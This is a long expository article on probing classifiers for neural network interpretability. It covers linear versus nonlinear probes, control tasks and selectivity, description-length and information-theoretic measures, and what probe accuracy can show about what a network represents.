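# Is Probing a Reliable Way to Interpret Neural Networks?

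## What a probe is and what its accuracy could mean

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of an input, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network contains and at what stage of its computation. The method takes little compute, works on almost any kind of network, and has been in regular use since about 2015. High accuracy may reflect something about the network, but it may also reflect the probe's own capacity to learn or a regularity in the test data, and researchers still disagree about how to tell these explanations apart.

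### Activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and produces a new list for the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer. An activation had a few hundred numbers in a typical network in 2016 and has several thousand in a current language model. A list of d numbers defines a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers speak of "activation space". They call a vector in that space, which specifies how far to move along each axis, a "direction".

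Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer adds its results to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write this roughly as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (perceptron output)

where h_ℓ is a token's activation after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the perceptron transforms each token's activation on its own. Whatever an early layer adds to the total can therefore persist through many later layers, even if none of them has any use for it.

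The numbers are unlabeled, and a single number rarely has one clear meaning, since the same position in the list often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A researcher therefore cannot look up a sentence's tense at, say, position 212, and has to train a probe to find out whether some combination of the numbers predicts the tense.

### A probing experiment from start to finish

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical experiment on networks that compress a whole sentence into one activation. One of its ten tasks was to predict from that activation whether the main verb is in the present or past tense.

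The researcher first freezes the network, keeping its weights fixed. Otherwise, training the probe could change the network and add the information the probe is meant to detect. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers and blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the network. Next, the researcher runs many sentences through the frozen network, saves the activations from the layer of interest, and labels each one, in this case as "present" or "past". Conneau's team took the labels for all 120,000 sentences of the task from a parser, a program that analyses grammar automatically.

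The researcher then splits the data into three sets. The researcher fits the probe on the training set, here 100,000 sentences, and chooses settings using a validation set of 10,000. The last 10,000 sentences form the test set, which plays no part in the fitting, and papers usually report accuracy on this set. Conneau and colleagues also made sure that each form of the main verb appeared in only one of the sets, so that a probe could not score well by memorising that "walked" is past.

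The most common kind of probe is linear. Its formula is

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W is a table of weights with one row per possible label, b holds one constant per label, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels this boils down to a single weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b. If the sum comes out above zero the probe's answer is "past", otherwise "present". Fitting the probe means searching for the weights that give the correct training labels the highest probability. For a linear probe this search has no local optimum to get stuck in, as Alain and Bengio point out, so nobody can blame a poor score on an unlucky search. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding*, proved a geometrical fact that gives a good score some bite. A linear classifier assigns each label a single convex region of the space, one without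 dents or holes, so high accuracy shows that inputs with the same label mostly lie together in one such region.

A multilayer probe has one or more extra layers between the activation and the answer:

ŷ = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Such a probe can pick out patterns that no weighted sum can, such as "past if exactly one of these two numbers is large". Conneau's team used one for their main results, in case the networks encoded some properties nonlinearly.

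Either kind of probe can overfit when it has many weights and few examples, which means it fits accidents of the training set and does badly on the test set. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The researcher minimises the prediction error plus some constant times the sum of the squared weights, as Köhn did. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried the penalty and dropped it because their probe did better on the validation set without it. Alain and Bengio had a harder case in Inception v3, an image classifier whose first layers produce a few million numbers per image. A single probe on one of those layers could take up several gigabytes, so they fitted their probes to a random subset of the numbers.

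Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, puts all of this into one notation. The original network f, trained on a dataset D_O, has activation f_l(x) at layer l for input x. The probe is g, and the probing dataset D_P pairs inputs with labels. The score is then Perf(g, f, D_O, D_P), which shows that a different probe or a different set of labelled sentences can give a different accuracy for the same network.

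### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers about word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one list per word, computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. Köhn complained that evaluations of larger systems, such as parsers, gave little insight into what the embeddings contributed. Köhn fitted linear classifiers to embeddings in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense, and reached 94.4 percent accuracy on part of speech with one popular kind of embedding. Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities, such as latitude or World Bank membership, from the embeddings of their names.

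In 2016 the method spread to the activations of larger networks. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) probed sentence activations for the sentence's length, whether a given word occurs in it, and which of two words comes earlier. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to successive layers of image classifiers and found that the probes' error fell with depth. In 2018 Conneau's team published data for ten tasks, ranging from predicting sentence length to detecting swapped clauses, in the hope that others would adopt it as a standard test.

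### Is 87.8 a good score?

Suppose a probe scores 87.8. Belinkov asks whether that is high or low, and the number by itself gives no answer.

A probe's accuracy should at least be compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Adi's team sorted sentences into eight bands of length, and always choosing the biggest band was right 20.1 percent of the time. Probes of their recurrent networks reached 82 to 87 percent, so 87.8 percent would have been a very good result. Gupta's team collected yes-or-no facts about cities, and nearly every answer was "no" because the list included every county and a city lies in only one. Always giving the more common answer was right 97 percent of the time, so 87.8 percent would have been a very poor result. Their probe reached 99 percent, only two points above the baseline. For countries it scored 90 percent against a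 baseline of 86. They also checked the country result with the F-score, which gives no credit for easy "no" answers, and the probe scored 0.51 against the baseline's 0.13, which showed much more clearly than accuracy that it had found something.

A score is also easier to interpret if we know the highest score possible. Köhn's embeddings ignore context, so a word like "put" has the same embedding in the present and past tense, and no probe can classify every use correctly. For the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, one of the team checked 200 test sentences and found that the parser had labeled 85 percent of them correctly. Several probes still scored around 90 percent. A sample of 200 leaves a few points of uncertainty, so the estimated ceiling may be too low. But a probe can also score above the true ceiling by reproducing the parser's mistakes, which is how the team explained the very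 high scores of a network they had trained on the same parser's output.

A tougher comparison uses a simpler representation of the same input. Probes for a sentence's tense reached 89.5 percent accuracy on the activations of a network trained to translate English into French, and 89.1 percent on the average of the sentence's word embeddings, which ignores word order. The network's lead over the average was only 0.4 points, compared with 39.5 over the majority baseline of 50 percent. Researchers also compare against networks with random weights and against tasks with random labels.

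### What a good score might mean

Even a score that beats every sensible baseline leaves its meaning open. Belinkov found that authors took good scores as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the words. The readings in circulation come to about five:

- The information is present, so that some function, however complicated, could recover the property from the activations.
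- The information is easy to extract, so that a simple function is enough.
- The network represents the property itself, as opposed to something that tends to accompany it.
- The network uses the information, in the sense that altering it would change the output in the way the information predicts.
- The probe will detect the property in new cases, perhaps including cases unlike its training data.

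Information can be present without being easy to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a page of the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to run. The same distinction applies to the layers of a network. By the data processing inequality, if Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. So no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, another image classifier, the error of linear probes fell from 99 percent on the input to 31 percent at the last layer they probed. Since the information cannot have grown, the lower error must reflect how accessible it had become.

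The calling codes in Gupta's data cast doubt on the third reading. The probe ranked countries by telephone calling code far better than its baseline did, with an average error of 12 percent of the list compared with 27 percent. On ISO's numeric country codes, it did slightly worse than the baseline. Calling codes follow geography, with numbers in the forties for western and northern Europe, while ISO codes run roughly in alphabetical order. The embeddings therefore more likely represent where countries are than what their calling codes are, and the probe learned to predict the codes from location.

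*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how a network forms a representation, the step from input to activation, from how it uses one, the step from activation to output. Probing can only test how a representation forms, because the network's own task plays no part in the experiment once the researcher has saved the activations. A probe can therefore show that a property is decodable, meaning that some probe predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline, even if the network ignores that information. Barez and colleagues treat detection as a goal in its own right, because a safety filter has to flag dangerous cases but need not explain how the network produced them.

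Low scores are ambiguous too. Adi and colleagues assumed that a property no classifier can predict is "not encoded in the representation", or not encoded in a useful way. The probe may also be too weak to find a property that is there.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes owe part of their appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. On the strong version of this view an activation is approximately a sum,

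h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is a direction standing for some concept and each α is the strength of that concept in the present input. If networks work like this, a weighted sum is just the tool for reading off a concept's strength, and a probe's weights also suggest a direction for the researcher to examine or alter. Lee's team counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis in order to justify a linear method and do not test it.

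The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses. It looks false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form covers only some concepts. It has a lot of evidence but is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be that some linear probe achieves an error below a stated threshold for a specific model, layer, property and dataset. Whether such a claim holds can depend on how the property is defined. In a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes scored only 62 to 75 percent when predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99 percent when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

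Whether a network stores a concept linearly and whether a linear probe can read it are also separate questions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the vector a concept adds to an activation and the weight vector that reads the concept out are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. For example, a toy network could store two concepts by adding x₁ times (1, 0) and x₂ times (1, 1), which gives the activation (x₁ + x₂, x₂). To recover x₁, a probe must subtract the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1) rather than the direction (1, 0) in which the network stored the concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that there is a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve even when storage is linear.

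### Four positions

Researchers take roughly four positions on how to interpret a probe's accuracy. Some hold that probes should be simple and that accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a control, such as the accuracy of the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. Others want the most powerful probe available because they aim to estimate how much information the activations contain. A third group doesn't accept that a network uses a property until someone has changed the activations and seen the output change accordingly. A fourth group wants to use probes as monitors and judges them by how well they detect the property in new cases, regardless of what the network does with the information.

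## The case for simple probes with controls

A powerful probe can learn to compute properties that the network doesn't compute itself. If no two sentences produce the same activation, each activation preserves everything about its sentence, and a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of the sentences. Suppose a network reads two numbers and stores them side by side without multiplying them. A large probe trained to predict the product can learn to multiply, so its high accuracy wouldn't show that the network had computed the product. A linear probe can't learn to do this, because a weighted sum of two numbers can't give their product. If a linear probe predicts the product well, the network must already have done most of the computation.

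On this view, a probe measures how easy a property is to extract. Ease matters because a layer can't add information about the input, but it can make that information easier for later layers to use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) replaced Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers with a comparison to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To learn about the representation, a researcher therefore has to limit the probe's own ability to learn the task and know how much of that ability remains.

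Another reason to choose linear probes is that they read activations in the same way as parts of a transformer do. The attention mechanism moves information between tokens using fixed tables of weights, and the output layer scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of the last activation. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that if a property is readable through such a linear step in every context, then the relevant part of the activation lies in the same subspace in every context, which is why a single probe can find it. Their proof assumes that the property is linearly readable, so it explains why linear probes succeed on such properties but not how many of a network's properties are linearly readable. The perceptron in each layer also applies a nonlinear function, and it may use information that no linear probe can read.

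### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a linear probe can memorise. One that sorts activations of 1,024 numbers into 45 parts of speech has about 46,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang set out to measure how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings followed by two recurrent layers, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English text.

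Their control task keeps the sentences and replaces the labels. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence and "the" a plural noun. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. It can still reach high test accuracy, because most words in the test set also occur in the training set. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

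Suppose a linear probe scores 97 percent on the real tags and 70 percent on the random ones, while a multilayer probe scores 97 and 92. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The probes do equally well on the real task, but the multilayer probe memorises so well that it could have reached 97 percent largely by learning which tag usually goes with which word. The linear probe is much worse at memorising, so its 97 percent is harder to explain unless the activations helped.

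The figures that Hewitt and Liang measured on ELMo's first recurrent layer were close to these:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the probe's hidden units, the numbers in its middle layer, from 1,000 to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point but more than tripled selectivity, which suggests that the usual multilayer probes were far bigger than they needed to be. Dropout, which switches off random numbers during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, lowered the larger multilayer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity, since a probe needs fewer examples to learn real parts of speech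 than to learn an arbitrary list.

The two probes also made different errors. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often labeled "Systems" a plural proper noun, while the annotators had labeled it singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them into its own category, but they did not test this.

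The case for simple probes still allows more complex ones on some tasks. One harder task was to predict which other word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. Its control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which were to attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last. A multilayer probe with default settings scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 and 82.4. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both kinds for selectivity, the best multilayer probe still scored higher than the best bilinear probe on the real task, 92.8 to 91.0. They concluded that the bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax, and that a multilayer probe is sometimes the right choice as long as researchers take its selectivity into account.

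### What a control score measures

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends partly on the activations, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. To apply a memorised list of tags, a probe first has to identify the word, and some activations make that easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe scored 71.2 percent on random tags with ELMo's first recurrent layer and 65.2 percent with the second, a difference that must come from the activations.

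Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. Earlier work found the first recurrent layer better than the second for parts of speech, and its accuracy is slightly higher (97.2 versus 96.6). But the second layer has higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from probes using the identity of the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech and is easier to decode from that layer. This is plausible, but higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer holds more grammatical information, because a layer that only made word identity harder to decode would also lower the control score.

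*Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered the same difficulty with a method that prompts the language model itself instead of using a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels cannot be encoded in the activations. An activation that identifies a word already contains the information needed to determine that word's random label.

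A different objection, from Belinkov, is that control tasks suit properties of words, and it is less clear how to build one for properties of sentences. A probe can memorise each word's random label in training and use it at test time because the same words recur. Whole sentences hardly ever recur, so if each had its own random label, even a very large probe would do no better than chance on new ones.

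Recent work avoids this problem by assigning the random labels to something else that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones help the model solve a task when a researcher copies them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

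*Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs as a control. On one task, its control probes stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. This rules out position as an explanation, but it shows little about how much the probe could memorise, because the control leaves no rule that carries over to new inputs.

So a control task measures how well a probe can do using one shortcut. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, but the control can't support that conclusion. Random word tags don't reveal whether a probe relies on a different property correlated with the target, as Gupta's probe relied on geography to predict calling codes.

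### Counting bits instead of errors

Researchers who use selectivity also have to search for a good probe size by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this search by treating probing as a data compression problem. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a trained probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is zero bits when p is 1 and one bit when p is one half. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

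The online code pays this cost indirectly. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained probe and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression, and both train the probe on it. She uses the result to compress the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S−1

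where K is the number of possible labels, S is the number of blocks, tᵢ is how many labels Alice has sent by the end of block i, and θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on those labels.

In an invented example, 1,000 labels of two classes are divided into blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take one bit each under any probe. One probe learns the pattern from these 100 and then uses 0.2 bits per label, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 87 percent. Its total is 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. A probe trained on activations from another layer uses 0.8 bits per label for the next 400 and 0.2 for the last 500, so its total is 100 + 400 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 520 bits. Both probes finish with the same accuracy, so an ordinary test score would not show the difference. The first probe's code is shorter because the pattern in its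 activations was easier to learn.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. Finding the shortest such code also prunes the probe. For ELMo's first recurrent layer, they started with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Pruning left 55 and 35 units when the probe was trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when it was trained on random tags.

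Description length improved on accuracy most clearly at ELMo's embedding layer. There, a multilayer probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3 percent against 93.7, but the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter on the real task for all ten. Description length also gave more consistent comparisons between layers. The recurrent layer with the higher accuracy varied with the random seed used to train the probe, but the first of the two always had the shorter code, at about 96,000 bits against 115,000 in the main run.

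Description length therefore agrees with accuracy, and disagrees with selectivity, about which ELMo layer is better for parts of speech. The disagreement arises because selectivity subtracts the control result. The random tags also took far more bits at the second layer than at the first (717,000 against 515,000), so a selectivity score computed in bits would favour the second layer too.

### Information that a limited reader can use

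Behind these measures is the idea that information is worth only as much as someone with limited means can get out of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let f[x](y) be the probability that predictor f gives to label y after seeing x. The uncertainty that remains is the smallest average loss any member of the family can achieve,

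H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

and the usable information is the amount by which seeing x lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest loss the family V can achieve without seeing x. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information, which advocates of the strongest possible probe want to estimate.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an intercepted message. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader with ordinary computing power can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, whereas by the data processing inequality, no processing of the message can increase its mutual information with the plans. The layers of ResNet-50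 likewise created information that linear probes could use. Usable information is also easier to measure. When the family is simple enough, the error in estimating it from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers.

Under this definition, choosing a linear probe amounts to a hypothesis about the form in which a network makes a property available. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, argue that researchers should state this hypothesis openly and choose the family of probes for reasons outside the theory. Unlike description length, the measure depends only on how well the best probe in the family predicts, not on how many examples are needed to find it.

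Their paper takes up the puzzle about ELMo's layers. Researchers usually measure what a layer adds to the word embeddings by probing both and subtracting the embeddings' score from the layer's, but the result can be badly misleading. For example, a layer might record whether an ambiguous word like "walk" is a noun or a verb in the current sentence, but nothing about any other word. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on the embeddings would score higher than a probe on this layer, and the subtraction would give a negative number even though the layer holds information the embeddings lack.

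Conditional probing lets the probe see the embeddings in both cases. If B is a word's embedding and h is its activation, the score is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where [B; h] is the two lists joined end to end and the 0 is a list of zeros that fills the space. The activation gets credit only for what it adds, and loses nothing for failing to repeat what B already provides.

With linear probes and fine-grained English tags, plain subtraction gave ELMo's two recurrent layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits beyond the embeddings, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. The first layer is still ahead, but most of its lead came from information already in the embeddings, much as Hewitt and Liang had guessed. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, plain subtraction made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available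 from the embeddings faded. Conditional probing made no difference for named entities and sentiment.

### What counts as simple

So far "simple" has mostly meant linear or small. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) shows that if only simplicity counts, the best representation for predicting parts of speech is a one-hot code, a list with one position for every word in the vocabulary, holding a 1 for the present word and 0 everywhere else. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot code gives as plainly as possible. Looking each word up in a dictionary made from the training data already gets 86 percent of English tags right. If only accuracy counts, the researcher ends up building the best possible tagger and learns little about the network.

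Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, sums up a representation in one number, though they advise against reporting it without the curve.

On the standard task of predicting parts of speech, one-hot codes and fastText word embeddings both beat the transformer BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity on one of the measures. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. When they switched to predicting the full grammatical structure of a sentence, BERT led in four of the five languages. In English, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. The exception was Marathi, where BERT scored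 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

Pimentel and colleagues used several different measures of a probe's complexity. One is the rank of its table of weights W, which is the number of independent weighted sums it can take of the activation. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, which grows with the size of the weights. A third is how well the probe memorises its training data after the researcher has shuffled the labels of individual tokens. Limiting the rank makes some solutions impossible, while penalising the nuclear norm only makes some less likely. Pimentel and colleagues warn that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher attributes to a network. They point out that description length has the same problem, because the variational code depends on which weights the researcher treats as likely in advance.

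Whichever definition a researcher picks, a simple probe can miss things. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and gave it a multilayer perceptron in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs the network got about 95 percent of its answers right, while a linear probe on the activations entering that output layer got about 20 percent. The activations did contain the answer, since the output layer computed it from them. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well. An ordinary transformer has a linear output layer, so linear probes can't miss its final answer in this way, but they could still miss a property that only the perceptrons in the middle layers use. A linear probe may also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels, as with the black and white discs in Othello.

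Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the right families of simple probes from a principle. They start from two networks that give identical scores to every output on every input. Under mild conditions, they prove, the activations of the two networks at the final layer can differ only by an invertible affine map,

h′ = Mh + b

which mixes the numbers and shifts them without losing anything. Since nothing in the networks' behavior favours h over h′, a claim about what they represent shouldn't depend on which one the researcher happens to have. So for every probe on h, the family should contain a probe on h′ that gives each input the same score. Linear probes pass this test. Probes that may use only a few of the numbers fail it, because M can spread one number over all the others.

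Lee and Kondor also require the probes to be shallow, meaning that each score in the family must be a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers from the activation. In a synthetic test where the label depended on whether two hidden signs were equal, linear probes did no better than chance, while quadratic probes were right every time.

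The theorem excludes multilayer probes because a family of fixed width fails the second test: adding two such probes together generally takes a wider one. The family passes the first test, symmetry, because a probe's first layer can absorb M and b. Anyone who prefers another definition of shallowness can keep multilayer probes. The symmetry requirement also affects complexity curves, since an invertible M leaves the rank of a linear probe's weights unchanged but can change their nuclear norm. Lee and Kondor establish the exact symmetry only for the final layer, and they expect that middle layers may have different or only approximate symmetries that would admit other families of probes.

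A probe that is shallow in their sense can still be large. A full quadratic probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers, for example, has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore favour a restricted quadratic probe built from the product of two weighted sums. They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three small language models from the Pythia series. They trained 30 linear probes for each word and fitted a second probe to the resulting 60 scores. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76 when the second probe was linear and 0.90 to 0.96 when it was a product probe. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the network had never processed them together and could not have compared them. The network had stored whether each word was singular or plural, and the product probe computed the agreement.

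## The case for the strongest possible probe

A limited probe is useful for testing how easy a property is to extract from a network's activations. It is poorly suited to measuring how much information about the property the activations contain, because a weak probe misses some of it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is fundamentally an attempt to measure how much information is there. They advise researchers to use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is.

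### Mutual information and its lower bound

Information theory measures uncertainty about a property T by its entropy,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

which is one bit for a fair coin and 3.61 bits for the parts of speech in the English data that Pimentel's team used. H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation R. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty:

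I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p of each label given each activation. A probe supplies an estimate q of those probabilities. Its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ q for the correct label, splits into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The probe's loss therefore can't fall below the true remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound:

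I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

In English, the best probe on BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about part of speech. A worse probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given a bound of 3.11 bits, also true but less informative. The bound depends on the average loss on new data, so memorising quirks of the training set does not raise it, although a small test set can still make the estimate a little too high.

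Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn to predict a linguistic property on new sentences if the activations contain information about it.

### A property that no linear probe can read

Suppose an activation consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the property is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The last column shows the output of a linear probe that predicts 1 when a + b is greater than 0.5.

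| a | b | Exclusive-or | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The property is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is one bit. The pair (a, b) determines the property, so the mutual information between them is also one bit. But no linear probe gets more than three of the four cases right. To get all four right, its score w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and zero or less for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so this sum would have to be positive and also zero or less, which is impossible.

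The linear probe does even worse when measured by loss. Its lowest possible loss is one bit, which it reaches by ignoring both inputs and giving each answer a probability of one half, so its lower bound is zero. A probe with two hidden units can compute max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1), which equals the exclusive-or in all four cases, so its bound can come as close to one bit as we like.

In real networks, linear probes may be able to detect the exclusive-or of two features. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses signs that language models often represent it linearly. This can happen if the activation contains the product ab as well as the features a and b, since the exclusive-or equals the weighted sum a + b − 2ab. The post considers whether such representations are by-products of some other useful computation, in which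 case even a linear probe could find an exclusive-or that the network doesn't use. On other tasks, linear probes can be less accurate than nonlinear ones. Lee and colleagues cite work on recovering the grammatical structure of sentences from activations, where a nonlinear probe was more accurate than comparable linear ones in several languages.

### What the data-processing inequality implies

A network computes its activations from the sentence S and has no other source of information about S's grammar. By the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues add the assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. In principle someone could then run BERT backwards and reconstruct the sentence, and since this too is only processing, it can't add information either:

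I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

In 2020 the assumption that different sentences produce different activations rested on a plausibility argument, that a continuous space has plenty of room for a countable set of sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). In these models, each token's activation depends only on the text up to that token. The distance between the activations of two prompts is a very smooth function of the network's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two prompts, some choice of weights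 makes the activations differ, so randomly chosen weights do so with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which isn't decoder-only.

They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. They recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from GPT-2 Small's activations for every token at one layer. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activation alone should also be possible, but they left an efficient method to future work.

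This undermines the claim that a network "has learned" a property when the evidence is the amount of mutual information, because the sentence already contained all of that information. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds for random initial weights as well as trained ones, so an untrained transformer keeps the information too. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a code assigning every sentence its own integer also keeps it. The amount depends only on how far a sentence determines the property, which is a fact about the language.

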